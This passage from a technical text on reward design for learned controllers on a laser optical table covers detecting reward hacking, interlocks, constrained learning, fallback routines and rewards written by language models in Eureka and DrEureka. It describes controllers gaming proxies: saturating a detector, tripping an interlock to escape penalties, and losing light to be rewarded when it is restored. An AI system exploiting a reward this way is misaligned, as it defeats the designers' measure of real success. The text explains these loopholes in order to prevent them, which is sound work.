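Hand-written policies reveal only the exploits that a designer can imagine. A short training run in a simulator, or on the instrument at low power, can reveal others if someone also records a measurement that the reward doesn't use. For the invented instrument, this could be the reading from a second detector with a fixed gain. If the return rises while that reading falls, the controller has probably found a loophole.

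The designer must also keep this measure out of any automatic decision about training. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of how humanoid robots learn in stages, points out that evaluation statistics and the gates that control when a task becomes harder can also be proxies. If the goal rises whenever the success rate passes 90%, and the software measures success with the saturated detector, a controller that only switches the gain would pass every stage.

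Inspecting the highest-scoring runs is more efficient than inspecting runs at random. If an exploit occurs in 20 of 1,000 episodes, a random sample of 20 has about a 67% chance of missing it. If the exploit earns more than any other behavior, all of the top 20 episodes will show it. But under the draft reward, saturating the detector earned less than a plain success, so a few random runs are worth watching too. An episode on the optical table lasted at most 40 seconds, so watching 20 would take less than 15 minutes, and the second sensor is likely to be a larger expense than that time.

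When a run looks odd, Knox and colleagues recommend changing the recorded run just enough to remove the odd behaviour, then comparing the two returns. Suppose a controller on the invented instrument approaches the goal, backs away and succeeds on the tenth step. It earns 9.1 under the corrected reward, but would have earned 9.5 without the detour. The reward already discourages the detour, so the designer should look for the cause in the learner or the motors. If the odd run had earned more, the reward would be at fault.

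### Requirements that belong outside the reward

A reward can't prevent mistakes that must not happen even once. In Richtmann and colleagues' first test run on the optical table, badly chosen action sizes damaged the mirror mounts. A penalty would not have helped, because a controller has to cause damage before it can learn from the penalty. The power meter also can't measure the strain on a mount, so the reward function would have had nothing to penalise.

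A limit on the agent's actions takes effect from the first move. Richtmann and colleagues clip any action that would take a motor outside a fixed range, which keeps the laser beam from wandering around the room. Limiting the size of each move slows the agent, because halving the limit doubles the number of actions needed to cover a long distance. A narrow range may also exclude the best position after the equipment has drifted. Software that enforces the range has to rely on a count of commanded steps, which these motors don't follow exactly. A mechanical stop or limit switch doesn't depend on that count.

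An interlock is a circuit or program that cuts the power or halts a run when a measurement passes a limit, whatever the policy commands. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) trained policies for a four-legged robot with one reward function under many different ranges of simulated friction, mass and other physical properties. With two ways of choosing these ranges, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously on the real robot, and many immediately tripped the interlock protecting its motors. The same reward function produced the study's best walking policies, so a reward that works well in one training set-up does not guarantee safe behaviour in another.

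Each time the interlock trips, the run is lost. If a trip also ends a training episode, the reward must penalize it as a failure, or the controller may learn to trip the interlock to avoid further penalties. Training should also include the limits, since an omitted limit contributed to the disruption on DIII-D.

Interlocks can also protect the training data. Richtmann and colleagues measured the laser's power before the beam reached the mirrors and paused training if the laser failed. Otherwise the training data would have included the loss of light as a result of the learner's last move.

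Constrained learning suits requirements that a laboratory can afford to break occasionally. Instead of choosing a penalty, the designer sets a limit:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J is the expected return of policy π, C is its expected cost, such as the number of times it loses the light per episode, and d is the highest acceptable cost. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training:

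λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the limit is 0.05 losses per episode, the controller currently averages 0.20 and η is 100, then λ rises by 15. It keeps rising until the losses fall below the limit. The designer therefore doesn't have to work out a penalty such as the 190 in the example above.

The limit applies only on average, and the controller will usually exceed it while λ is still adjusting, so this method would not have protected the mirror mounts. Every change in λ also changes the reward, which can slow learning, as the gradually tightening reward may have done on TCV. The final policy can't achieve a higher return than the best unconstrained policy, and its return may be much lower if the limit is strict.

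A conventional controller can take over when the learned one reaches a bad state. On the optical table, a hand-written routine restored the light between episodes. If the power was between 9% and 20%, the routine reversed the last action and then moved one motor at a time in whichever direction raised the power. Below 9%, it first returned the motors to positions that had once given good light, then moved them at random until some light came back. These recoveries take time, and the learned controller gets no practice at them.

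A fallback can create a loophole if the episode continues after it takes over. If every rise in power is rewarded, a controller could learn to lose the light so that it is rewarded when the fallback restores the power. Ending the episode when the fallback takes over, as Richtmann and colleagues did, prevents this.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can now do the trial and error of reward design. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its simulator, and asked it to write a reward function as a program. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates. The software trained a policy with each candidate and scored the policy with a separate fitness function, such as the success rate. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, its score and a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and used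 them to write the next 16. Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. On the nine tasks where the researchers tested removing the record of the separate parts, the average score fell by 28.6%. The comparison with human designers is somewhat uneven, because a search could try up to 80 candidates while the human reward was fixed. All the candidates trained with one algorithm, whose settings stayed the same for each task. A search like this could easily overfit a reward to its learner, and the experiments didn't test for that.

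The method also depends on the fitness function, which is itself a proxy and can miss things that people easily see. For a simulated running humanoid, the researchers replaced the automatic feedback with comments from a person, which led to a safer and more stable gait. The humanoid ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the one trained with the original reward.

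The same problem was more serious on hardware. In the *DrEureka* experiments, Ma and colleagues used Eureka's method to write a reward for the four-legged robot, which was meant to walk at 2 metres per second. The policy trained with this reward did not walk at all on the real robot. The researchers found that policies can often score higher by overworking the motors, so a search based only on simulated scores tends to favour rewards without safety terms. They therefore told the language model to consider stability and smoothness when writing the reward.

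| Reward | Variation in the simulator | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| Language model, safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| Language model, safety instruction | Chosen by people | 1.35 |
| Language model, safety instruction | Chosen by language model | 1.66 |
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 |

In the first two rows, the robot walked only with the instruction. This suggests that the instruction mattered, although two searches can produce different rewards by chance. With the same human-chosen simulator variation, the language model's reward did about as well as the human one (1.35 and 1.32). Most of the improvement over the human design therefore came from how the language model varied the simulator. The first policy may have failed because it exploited the simulator, but the researchers don't describe a particular exploit,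 and an ordinary failure to transfer would look the same.

More recent work adds little about such rewards on hardware. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes the failure of this same robot. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model to generate the reward and gives examples of real robots that improved as a result, but selected examples can't show how often such a reward trains the wrong behavior. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) lists faults in generated reward code, including misused simulator variables and shaping that is too weak. It also notes that its generated rewards generally lack the potential-based form, so they need the same test against bad policies as any hand-written reward. A designer can run that test before training because the rewards are readable code.

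The main obstacle to using a reward search like Eureka's on an instrument is that it requires many full training runs, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out. On the optical table, a run for the easier goals took 20 hours, so trying 80 candidate rewards would take more than two months. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used a much smaller search in simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote two candidates in each of two rounds. Trying four candidates on the table would take a little over three days. A simulator would be far quicker, but the search could then select a reward that works only because of the simulator's errors.
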